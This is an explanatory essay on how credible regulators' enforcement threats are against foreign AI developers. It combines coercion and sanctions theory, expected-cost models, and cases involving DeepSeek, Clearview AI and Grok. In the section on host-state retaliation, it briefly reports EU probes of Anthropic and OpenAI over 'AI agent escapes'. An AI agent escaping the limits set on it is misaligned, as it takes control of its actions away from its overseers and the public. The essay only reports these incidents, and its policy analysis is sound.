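# Credibility of enforcement threats against AI developers in jurisdictions that resist

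## What makes an enforcement threat credible

An enforcement threat joins a demand to a penalty for refusing it. The threat is credible if the company expects the government to carry it out after a refusal. Companies rarely doubt threats from a government whose courts can reach their offices, bank accounts and directors. Doubt arises when the company is in another country whose government will not help. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this situation common, because people all over the world use systems built by a few firms, mostly in the United States and China. A government that wants one of those firms to pause a project, disclose information or change course may have to press its demand from abroad. Most of the theory about when threats are credible comes from the study of wars and economic sanctions.

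In an early example, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent a request for information on 28 January 2025 to the two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot. According to the resulting order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to them. The authority found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in. In a press release, Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it called the reply wholly insufficient. It ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and warned of criminal penalties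 and administrative fines if they did not.

In this case, the Garante is the sender, the body that makes the demand and threatens the penalty. DeepSeek's two companies are the target. China is the host state, which may help the sender, ignore it or oppose it. The cost-bearers are anyone who loses when the sender carries out its threat, such as Italians who liked the chatbot and any Italian firm that had built a product on it.

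### Making rules and enforcing them

In its reply, DeepSeek disputed the Garante's power to make rules for it, which lawyers distinguish from the power to compel obedience. The Garante had a good case that it could make rules for DeepSeek, because the GDPR covers any company, wherever it is based, that offers services to people in the Union, and people in Italy were using the chatbot. But the power to compel, called enforcement jurisdiction, stops at the border. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the 1927 *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Courts have a third power, to hear and decide cases, but it is of limited use by itself. A court in Rome can rule against a company in Hangzhou, but to collect the money, somebody must find assets in Italy or persuade a court elsewhere to help.

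The Italian order soon ran into this limit. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the companies had only partly complied: the app was no longer in the stores, but anyone who had already downloaded it could still use it, and the website remained open to Italians. The authority wrote to an association of internet providers, which does not include the largest ones, to point out the offence. It did not ask them to block the site because no Italian law gave it that power in privacy cases, though such laws exist for copyright and illegal betting. The providers said they were open to dialogue but did not block the site. The authority had to look for help from the communications regulator or parliament.

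Longo's explanation is that large American technology firms have offices and substantial business in Europe, so they tend to comply, if slowly, while a firm with neither can defy the rules with little risk. Events in Ireland fit this explanation. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Irish data-protection regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and that X confirmed it had suspended the practice. A few weeks later, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several global technology companies dropped plans to train on users' private messages. The Irish regulator leads on GDPR matters for these companies across the EU. The comparison with DeepSeek is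 limited, because the companies in Ireland gave up one source of training data and kept their European business, whereas the Garante told DeepSeek to stop serving Italians altogether on the terms it had been using, so the Irish demands were easier to obey as well as easier to enforce.

A host state can make its threats credible far more easily. AFP's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, three days after launching Fable 5 to the public. No foreign regulator could count on an American company to comply like this.

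A sender abroad has to rely on what it controls at home. It can fine a target that keeps assets on its territory, or close its market if it can direct the app stores and internet providers there. If its firms make chips that the target needs, it can stop the supply. Only force reaches directly into the host state, and it invites force in return. Legal authority gives a sender the right to make a demand but not the means to enforce it, and even that authority can be disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act applies to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

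### Stopping something already under way

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he called "compellence", which uses threats to make an adversary do something. He illustrated the difference with two cars. If I park mine across your path, you decide whether we collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash.

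A demand to pause is usually compellence, since the developer is already training or selling the system. A rule against a kind of training that nobody has begun would be deterrence. Schelling noted that a threat meant to stop an activity already under way is much like compellence, even if it is described as deterring someone from continuing. The sender has to make the next move and set a deadline for compliance.

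He thought compellence was harder than deterrence for several connected reasons. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because the sender never has to carry it out if it works. A compellent threat often convinces the other side only once the punishment has started, and the punishment must then continue until that side gives way. So the sender needs a penalty that it can tolerate for that long. Deadlines are also hard to set: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." For example, a developer given six months to stop a training run may complete the run before the deadline.

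The sender must also make clear how much it wants. An order to do something is seldom as clear as an order to do nothing. An order to pause, for example, may leave unclear whether it covers only training or also the use of a finished model inside the company, and whether the developer may keep improving a model it has already released. Schelling described how an adversary tests an unclear commitment in small steps, none large enough to provoke a response, like a child who is told to stay out of the water and starts by dipping his feet. A developer could test a vague order to pause in the same way. Because the target must maintain a pause, the sender also needs a threat it can repeat or a pledge it can hold on to after the pressure ends.

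Schelling described ways to avoid some of these problems. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against American wishes and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The threat worked, and it gave the French no attack to resist. Refusing to sell chips to a developer has the same advantage, because the sender only has to stop supplying them and the pressure then builds without further action. But the French army depended entirely on American supplies, and a developer that can buy or make chips elsewhere is in a better position to hold out.

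Every threat also needs to assure the target that complying will spare it the penalty. Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain must appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, since otherwise the victim has no reason to change it. Deterrence largely provides this assurance, because the target sees that it goes unpunished each day it refrains from acting. In compellence, the target has to give something up first and trust the sender not to demand more. A developer that agrees to a three-month pause may wonder whether a demand for a longer one will follow. The Italian order against DeepSeek gave little such assurance. It declared DeepSeek's past processing unlawful and reserved further decisions until the end of an investigation, so a company that obeyed immediately could still have faced a penalty.

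### The target's sum and the sender's

One can put the target's choice as a comparison of expected costs. Let C be what it costs the target to comply and S the penalty. Let p be the chance that the sender detects a refusal, and q the chance that the sender, having detected it, acts. Let a be the chance that the target suffers the penalty even though it complied. A target that refuses expects to lose p × q × S. One that complies loses C for certain and expects to lose a × S on top. It therefore does better to comply if

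C < (p × q − a) × S

This model leaves out pride, politics and the target's attitude to risk. It counts the penalty at the value the target expects to bear, so a fine that nobody can collect has an S of zero, whatever figure the regulator announces. It also shows that the assurance matters as much as the threat. If a is at least as large as p × q, the right-hand side is zero or less, and no penalty, however large, will bring compliance. A sender therefore gains nothing by threatening a larger penalty against targets that expect it to punish them even if they comply.

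Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20bn, complying with a demand would cost it €500m, and the sender would detect a refusal with probability 0.8. Suppose first that the penalty is a single fine of 3% of turnover, or €600m. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the ceiling for fines under the AI Act as 3% of global turnover or €15m. Even if the developer is certain that the sender will act on a detected refusal, and that complying will keep it safe, refusing has an expected cost of 0.8 × €600m = €480m, which is €20m less than the cost of complying. Greater resolve on the sender's part would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the sender is certain to act.

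If the penalty is instead exclusion from a market worth €2bn to the developer, refusing costs 0.8 × q × €2bn, which exceeds €500m once q is above 0.31. The threat can therefore work even if the developer thinks exclusion is unlikely. If the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of being excluded despite complying, the threshold rises to 0.44.

| Penalty | Total (S) | q needed if a = 0 | q needed if a = 0.1 |
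|---|---|---|---|
| One fine | €600m | above 1, so impossible | above 1, so impossible |
| Two fines | €1.2bn | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Three fines | €1.8bn | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Exclusion from the market | €2bn | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Repeated fines thus come close to exclusion, at least in theory. The table assumes that the developer pays the €500m cost of complying only once. If complying costs €500m every year, as a pause with no end date might, each year's fine must outweigh another €500m, and it is too small to do so. Repetition does raise p towards 1, because the sender knows where to look after the first finding, and a yearly fine of €600m is then enough if q is above 0.83. But each fine is a new decision for the sender, and the developer has to believe that the sender will keep imposing them.

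That belief depends on the sender's own sum. Call G the gain from enforcing in the case at hand and R the value of a reputation for enforcing. Against these stand K, the costs that fall on the sender's own side, and T, the cost of retaliation, meaning any penalty that the host state imposes in return. The sender does better to act if

G + R > K + T

G may be small by the time the sender has to decide whether to impose the penalty. The target has already refused, and the developer may have finished training the model or released it, so the penalty may no longer achieve what the sender wanted. The sender's remaining reason to act is mostly R, the effect on the next developer. Schelling similarly said that reprisals cannot undo an act but can discourage its repetition by making it a losing bargain. He also thought that a state that abandons one commitment discredits its others. A sender that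 expects many similar cases therefore has more reason to act than one that expects no more.

The target cannot see these quantities, so q is its estimate of the chance that the sender expects to gain more than it loses by acting. Suppose the invented developer estimates that excluding it would gain the sender €1.5bn, reputation included, and cost firms and workers on the sender's side €1bn. It does not know whether the sender also expects the host state to retaliate, which would cost another €1bn. The sender will act if it expects no retaliation, since €1.5bn is more than €1bn, but will hold back if it expects retaliation, since its losses would then total €2bn. So q is the chance that the sender expects no retaliation. The developer complies when q is 0.6. If the host state then threatens retaliation strongly enough to lower q to 0.3, the developer refuses, even though the penalty is the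 same.

Cost-bearers can change q by more than that. If businesses in the sender's country would lose €1.6bn without the developer, the sender will not act even if there is no retaliation, and q is zero. If a rival supplier could take over most of the customers and reduce that loss to €0.4bn, the sender will act even in the face of retaliation, because the €1.5bn benefit exceeds the €1.4bn total cost, and q is 1. A target therefore has good reason to make itself hard to replace and to make sure its customers complain early and in public, while a sender has reason to arrange substitutes or compensation before making a threat. As with all economic sanctions, the penalties that hurt a developer most, such as closing a market, also tend to hurt its customers most. A fine costs the sender's public almost nothing, so the threat of one is easier to believe, but the fine in the example is too small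 to matter.

Host states have begun trying to influence T. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry responded that Beijing would "take all necessary measures" to safeguard its interests. The ministry named no measure and in the same statement urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue, so the threat committed Beijing to little. Still, it came in response to an order that bound only America's own agencies. In Europe, the worry is how Washington will react. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two companies, though officially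 it had only asked for information. The article added that the probes could raise tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A developer estimating q would take all of this into account, whether or not the American government ever acts.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that would carry out its threat is hard to tell from one that is bluffing, because both can say the same things. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can set itself apart from a bluffer. It can tie its hands by arranging matters so that backing down later will hurt it. Or it can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, that it pays for whatever happens afterwards. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, traces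 the idea of tied hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s on how the United States could make its promises to distant allies believable.

Tying hands adds the cost of backing down to the sender's calculation. If backing down would cost the sender an extra €600m, then in the invented example it gains by acting even when it expects retaliation (2.1 against 2), and a developer that knows this should comply. Sunk costs do not change the sender's calculation, because the money is gone whether or not it acts. They lead the target to raise its estimate of G + R, since a government that cared little about the outcome would not have spent so much. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war, since a government that cannot back down will sometimes meet an opponent that will not either.

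Real measures often both show that a threat is serious and make it easier to carry out. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argued this about military moves, which cost money and also change what happens if fighting starts. Similarly, a regulator that hires engineers and builds a laboratory for testing models shows that it is serious and makes its next case cheaper to bring. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction between these two effects to the ways international institutions influence what states do.

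Fearon's main example of tied hands is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then dropping it. The European Commission may have taken on a small audience cost on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports his answer that the AI Act was no longer just rules on paper and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models. The Commission would be embarrassed if it never acted after saying that. But Regnier said "can" and confined the power to extreme cases, so the Commission could let almost any case go without breaking its word.

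In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders seldom make threats too definite to back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether the leader has been consistent. The usual example is Barack Obama's "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria. He did not enforce it, and the political scientist Albert Wolf notes that American public opinion largely approved. As a counterexample, Wolf attributes the fall of Ehud Olmert's Israeli government in large part to its failure to make good on threats in the 2006 Lebanon war.

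Defenders of the theory fairly reply that if audience costs are high, leaders will avoid making threats they do not mean to keep, so the historical record will contain few leaders who were punished for backing down. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* makes this point about biased samples, despite its title. The scarcity of cases therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory. The evidence is even less useful to a developer deciding whether to believe a regulator, because the disputed cases concern threats of war. A Commission spokesman is not elected, and few voters anywhere would turn on a government for failing to recall a chatbot they use at work.

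A government can tie its hands by means other than public opinion. Schelling thought that the American warnings against putting missiles in Cuba lacked the automatic quality that would have made them fully believable. A legislature could make a threat more automatic by passing a law that cuts off a developer's market access on a fixed date unless it has complied, and that gives no official the power to decide otherwise. The target would then have to estimate only whether the legislature would repeal the law in time. The drawback, as in Fearon's model, is that the law would take effect even if the host state's retaliation turned out far worse than anyone had expected. Knowing this, those who would bear the costs would fight the law hardest before it passed.

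## Who pays for economic sanctions and how often they work

Governments face this kind of opposition whenever they use economic sanctions, which cut trade, aid or finance with another country until it changes a policy. Sanctions are also the best-documented threats of economic harm, and one dataset covers more than a thousand cases. Estimates of how often they work range from about 4% to 56%, largely because researchers disagree about what counts as a case and as success.

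### Counting successes

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after its coup in 2000. Since its first version in 1983, the study has found that sanctions achieve their aims in about a third of cases. The 1990 edition scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. If the sender got everything it asked for (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2), the case scored 8 and counted as a failure.

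Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. He attributed 18 of the 40 outcomes to force. White rule in Rhodesia, for example, ended 14 years after sanctions began, under pressure from a guerrilla war. Of the other 17 cases, he found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and could not tell what had decided the outcome in three. The 1990 edition had counted the League of Nations' action against Greece in 1925 as a success, although the League had rejected sanctions and threatened Greece with warships.

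Pape's rules make force more likely to get the credit, however. If a target conceded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he credited the threat unless the target's leaders had credibly said otherwise. He attributed the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, though many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, challenged the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin suggested that the two sides might be talking about different things. Pape wanted to know what sanctions can achieve by themselves. A regulator facing a foreign developer needs to know this too, because it will rarely have force as an option.

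*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset, TIES, which also covers threats that senders never carried out. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the 1,412 cases. The outcome is missing for 388 cases, some of them ongoing, and the success rate depends on whether one counts these as failures or excludes them.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
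|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115 | Aim at least partly achieved, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | the same 115 | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 | Target gives in, wholly or partly | 27% (37.5% of known outcomes) |
| Morgan and colleagues, coders' ratings | 1,412 | Sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 32% (44% of known outcomes) |
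| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | 1,412 | Target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% (56% of known outcomes) |

The highest rate thus includes settlements in which the sender also made concessions. TIES also records what the target did but not how much the sanctions contributed, so it may include outcomes that Pape would have attributed to other causes. Nearly half its cases are pure trade disputes, which Hufbauer and colleagues meant to exclude. After 2000 the United States threatened countries that had joined the International Criminal Court unless they exempted Americans from prosecution, and TIES counts this one campaign as 71 cases, 5% of its total.

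Elliott warned in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases in her study differ greatly and that its statistical models fit them poorly. None of these rates can be used as the probability that a particular threat will work.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

Studies of imposed sanctions may understate what threats of sanctions achieve. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they start. Governments therefore impose sanctions mainly on targets that have decided to bear them.

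Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions, and 40 of them would lose less by conceding than by enduring the sanctions. If all 40 believe the threats, they concede immediately. The governments then sanction the other 60, and none of them concedes. A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of zero, although 40% of the threats worked. If 10 of the 40 thought the threats were bluffs and conceded only when sanctions began, the researcher would find 10 successes in 70 cases, or 14%.

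Drezner predicted that most successes would come at the threat stage. In TIES, 262 of the 576 successes under the broad definition came before the sender had imposed anything, and 314 came afterwards. A study that ignored threats would miss 45% of the successes, which supports a weaker form of his argument. But imposed sanctions succeeded in at least 37% of cases, so they cannot all have been hopeless. Many targets held out against the threat and then gave in. Some may have thought the sender was bluffing. Others may have been convinced only once the punishment started, which Schelling thought was often how compellence works.

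The success rate of threats alone is harder to estimate. Dividing the 262 early successes by the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat gives 46%, but this leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. If all 845 imposed sanctions had begun with a threat, the rate would be 262 out of 1,412, or 19%. Some senders imposed sanctions without a prior threat, so the true rate is between 19% and 46%.

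In the other 305 cases that never went beyond a threat, the dataset records neither a concession nor a settlement. Some of these have no known outcome, but in others the sender dropped the threat. Morgan and colleagues closed a case if they found no mention of sanctions in the year after the last news report of the threat. This record gives a developer some reason to wait and see whether a government will carry out its threat.

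TIES also leaves out most of the deterrent effect of standing laws. American law in effect threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism, but Morgan and colleagues count such a law only when a state breaks it. They reasonably argue that counting every law-abiding state as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work. If a market rule kept a developer from ever starting on a forbidden kind of system, data collected this way would not show it.

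### Losses at home

Senders drop many of their threats, so it matters who would pay for carrying them out. In one version of the invented example in the previous section, excluding a developer gained the sender €1.5bn and cost its firms and workers €1bn. Suppose ten firms bear the whole cost, €100m each, while 50 million people share the gain, €30 each. If a firm can lower the chance of enforcement by five percentage points by spending €2m on lobbying, the spending is worthwhile, because it saves the firm €5m on average. Few people would give up an afternoon for €30, especially if their effort would probably change nothing. The government will therefore hear much more from the firms that bear the cost than from the people who share the gain, even though the gain is larger.

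The economist Mancur Olson gave the general explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People enjoy a shared benefit even if they did not help win it, so most members of a large group leave the work to others. In a small group, each member may have enough at stake to act even if nobody else does. Firms can also see their losses in their order books, whereas the people a safety rule would protect cannot tell in advance who they are. Elizabeth Rogers, whom Pape quotes, thought sanctions had a worse reputation than they deserved, partly because they have "no natural advocate or constituency".

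For example, American farmers objected in 1980 when President Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, even though his government bought up grain to support prices. Argentina sold the Soviet Union much of the grain it needed. Ronald Reagan promised in his election campaign to lift the embargo and did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

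Firms can also undermine sanctions by ignoring them. *When Are Sanctions Effective* (Bapat and Kwon 2014) models a government deciding whether to enforce announced sanctions against its own firms. Enforcement makes those firms lose business, which foreign competitors may pick up. But if firms expect the government not to enforce the sanctions, they keep trading and the target suffers little harm. When the sanctioning country's firms have a large share of the target's market, stopping trade could hurt the target most, but it would also do the most harm to those firms. A country with a tiny share can enforce sanctions with little harm to its own firms but has little leverage over the target. A country that makes most of a developer's chips is in the same position as one with a large market share, and Nvidia's lobbying against limits on its sales to China is what the model would predict.

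Interest groups sometimes favour sanctions, since a ban on imports, for example, brings domestic producers more customers. The economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg argued in 1988 that interest groups in a country shape the sanctions it imposes. European AI firms would gain customers if the European Commission excluded an American rival, and their support might offset complaints from the rival's customers. But if the American firm suspected that the real aim was to protect its competitors, it would doubt that complying would prevent its exclusion.

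Public anger can also outweigh commercial losses for a time. Cato Unbound cites the symbolic sanctions President Reagan imposed after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Officials had little hope of changing Soviet policy, but the sanctions may have satisfied the public. A government might penalize a developer for the same reason after a serious accident. Public anger makes the penalty more likely, but it gives the developer a reason to comply only if compliance would calm the public.

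### Third countries

Argentina's grain sales were what the political scientist Bryan Early calls sanctions-busting. In his book *Busted Sanctions* (2015), he examined about sixty years of American sanctions and concluded that they fail mainly because other countries help the target. Some give aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did to Cuba. Others profit from trade that American firms have given up. Early found that the countries profiting from this trade were often American allies and partners, which can expect lenient treatment if Washington objects. Traders in Dubai, for instance, made good money supplying Iran.

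A developer excluded from one market can sell in others, and a third country may invite it to move its data centres there. A larger coalition leaves fewer such options. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) recommended that governments seek partners before imposing sanctions because the target then has fewer other markets to turn to. Among TIES cases with a known outcome, the target gave in at least partly in 51% of multilateral cases and 31% of unilateral ones. Coalitions may not explain the whole difference, because governments probably find it easier to unite behind demands that a target can accept.

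### When paying shows resolve

Costs to the sender can also strengthen a threat. In a model by the economists Eaton and Engers, sanctions that hurt both sides can still win concessions, and the threat alone may be enough if the sender's decision to carry it out depends on how the target responds. *Costly Interference*, another theoretical paper, treats sanctions as a mix of bargaining and a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other. It finds that the target is more likely to give in when the sanctions cost the sender more.

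This is surprising, but a simplified war of attrition shows how it can happen. Let the sender gain V when the target gives in and pay c for each month that the sanctions last. Let h be the chance that the target gives in during the next month. The sender has a reason to carry on only if

h × V ≥ c

If V is €600m and c is €20m, carrying on is worthwhile for the sender only if h, the chance that the target gives in, is at least 1 in 30. If c rises to €60m, h must be at least 1 in 10. In the standard equilibrium of such a contest, the target gives in just often enough to make the sender indifferent between stopping and carrying on, so h equals c/V and rises with the sender's costs. A government that keeps up expensive sanctions therefore probably has a good chance of success.

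This reasoning assumes that the sender is a single decision-maker that also bears the costs of the sanctions. When exporters bear them, they may persuade the government to lift the sanctions long before the target concedes, and a target that sees them lobbying has a reason to wait. These costs also differ from Fearon's sunk costs because the sender can stop them by backing down. They are the best evidence of resolve when the government knew about them before imposing the sanctions and kept the sanctions in place despite protests from the firms that bear them.

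### From trade disputes to AI developers

A demand on a developer differs from the cases in these datasets, partly because the targets in TIES are all states. The United States was also the main sender in 48% of the cases, so they largely show what the world's biggest economy could do to others and are weaker evidence of what Europe could do to an American company.

The many trade disputes in TIES are also a poor guide because the sender's own industries have often asked for the threat and want the government to carry it out, while no industry may support a demand to pause a dangerous project. Pape left trade disputes out because the target of a trade threat asks which choice will make it richer, while the target of political sanctions usually knows that it would be richer if it conceded, and resists because it values something else more. But a developer is a business and may well reason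 as governments do in trade disputes.

The developer may also have far more to lose by complying than a government has in a tariff dispute. In the earlier example, the developer risked exclusion from a market worth €2bn and had a 0.8 chance of being detected. Even if the sender were certain to act, the threat could not make the developer give up anything worth more than €1.6bn. A company that expects its next model to make it the industry leader might value that model at tens of billions.

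Past sanctions offer little evidence about stakes of this size. In their 1990 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues estimated that the target lost 1% of its national product or less in 22 of the 40 successes. Either those targets cared little about what they conceded, or something other than the sanctions persuaded them.

The host state may refuse to let its company give in, even if the company wants to. Pape argued that nationalism leads states to endure considerable punishment before yielding to foreigners, and that modern governments can soften the damage by finding substitutes. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, added that a state expecting further disputes with the sender also worries that conceding now will hurt it later. By this reasoning, Washington would resist a demand from Beijing more firmly than the same demand from Brussels.

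Sanctions may also be too slow to stop a training run, since about half of the TIES cases with a known end date lasted longer than a year.

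## European fines on Clearview AI

Fines on foreign companies face much less domestic opposition than sanctions do, but they are hard to collect. Between 2022 and 2024, five European data-protection authorities fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, about €100m in total, but the company kept operating.

Clearview's software searches the public internet for pictures of faces, copies them without asking the people in them, and converts each face into numbers that a computer can compare. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photos with links to the pages they came from, which often reveal who the person is. Clearview says its database holds over 60 billion photos, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

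| Authority | Announced | Fine | Further penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20m | |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m | |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | |
| France | October 2022 | €20m | €5.2m in May 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m | Up to €5.1m threatened for not complying |

The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting pictures of people in their countries and to delete those it had. The French regulator gave it two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the regulator added the €5.2m. There is no public record that the company has paid any of these sums. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* describes the company as systematically ignoring the European fines.

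After the Dutch decision, Clearview's chief legal officer said the GDPR did not apply to the company because it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU. He also said the fine was unenforceable. His claim about the GDPR's reach was weaker than his claim about enforcement, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there.

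British courts have spent three years on whether Clearview does that. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the £7.5m fine because the company served only foreign police and security agencies, and Clearview AI announced that it was outside the British regulator's jurisdiction. The regulator appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) upheld three of its four grounds. The judges held that building a searchable database of faces can count as monitoring, and that having foreign governments as customers does not put a private company outside the law's scope.

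Clearview then obtained permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). The court scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police is not grounds for an exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

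If deletion would end the business, the cost of complying, C, is the value of the whole company. Clearview would then have a reason to refuse even if it expected to pay the fine in full.

### Collecting a fine abroad

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* explains how Britain's communications regulator collects unpaid fines. If the company has assets in Britain, Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the assets. If it has none, Ofcom must find assets or responsible people abroad, often with help from foreign police and private investigators. It must then serve legal papers and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some firms register in places that publish little about who owns them, so the search may fail before any court is involved.

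Clearview's location is well known, so the obstacle to collecting the European fines is getting an American court to enforce them. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825. The Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a person who suffered harm. A data-protection fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it very probably counts as penal. Getting a European court to confirm the debt first would not help much, since American judges look at what the debt is for. Most American states have also adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments, which excludes fines and penalties.

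Treaties do not make these fines enforceable in the United States. The 2019 Hague Convention requires its members to recognise each other's judgments in civil and commercial cases, but *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing*, by the law firm Katten, points out that it excludes administrative matters, which include regulators' fines. If a European court awarded compensation to people in the photographs, the rule on penalties would not block it, though Clearview could still object that the American constitution protects copying public pictures.

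American law did change what Clearview does. In May 2022, the month of the British fine, the company settled a case under Illinois's law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States, and an American court could punish it for breaking that agreement.

### Managers, customers and intermediaries

A regulator that cannot reach a company may still be able to reach its managers. On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. Austria makes some deliberate violations of data-protection law a crime, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that the executives could face jail. However, a complaint only asks prosecutors to act. The United States is also unlikely to extradite anyone for something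 that is legal there, so the threat works mainly on managers who want to visit Europe, though for them it can be strong. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and within weeks Telegram said it would give the authorities more data about suspected criminals. Durov had a French passport and a reason to be in France, whereas an executive who doesn't need to visit Europe would miss only some holidays and conferences by staying away.

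Regulators can reach Clearview's customers more easily than Clearview itself. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could expect heavy fines if they used it. These threats are credible because the customers cannot leave the regulators' jurisdiction. But once a company has no local customers, the regulator has no one left to threaten. Clearview has no British police clients, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

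Internet providers, payment companies, app stores and other intermediaries that carry a service to its users could do little against Clearview, because Europeans do not use it. They matter more for a chatbot. The Garante could not make Italian internet providers block DeepSeek's website. But in June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. She had asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China unlawfully or to withdraw the app, and it had done neither.

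The app stores must examine a report of this kind and decide whether to remove the app, and they may become liable themselves if they leave up something clearly illegal. Both have offices, staff and large revenues in Europe, so regulators can collect penalties from them that they could not collect in Hangzhou. But Kamp had to convince two companies that might have read the law differently, and removing the app does not affect the website or copies of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run.

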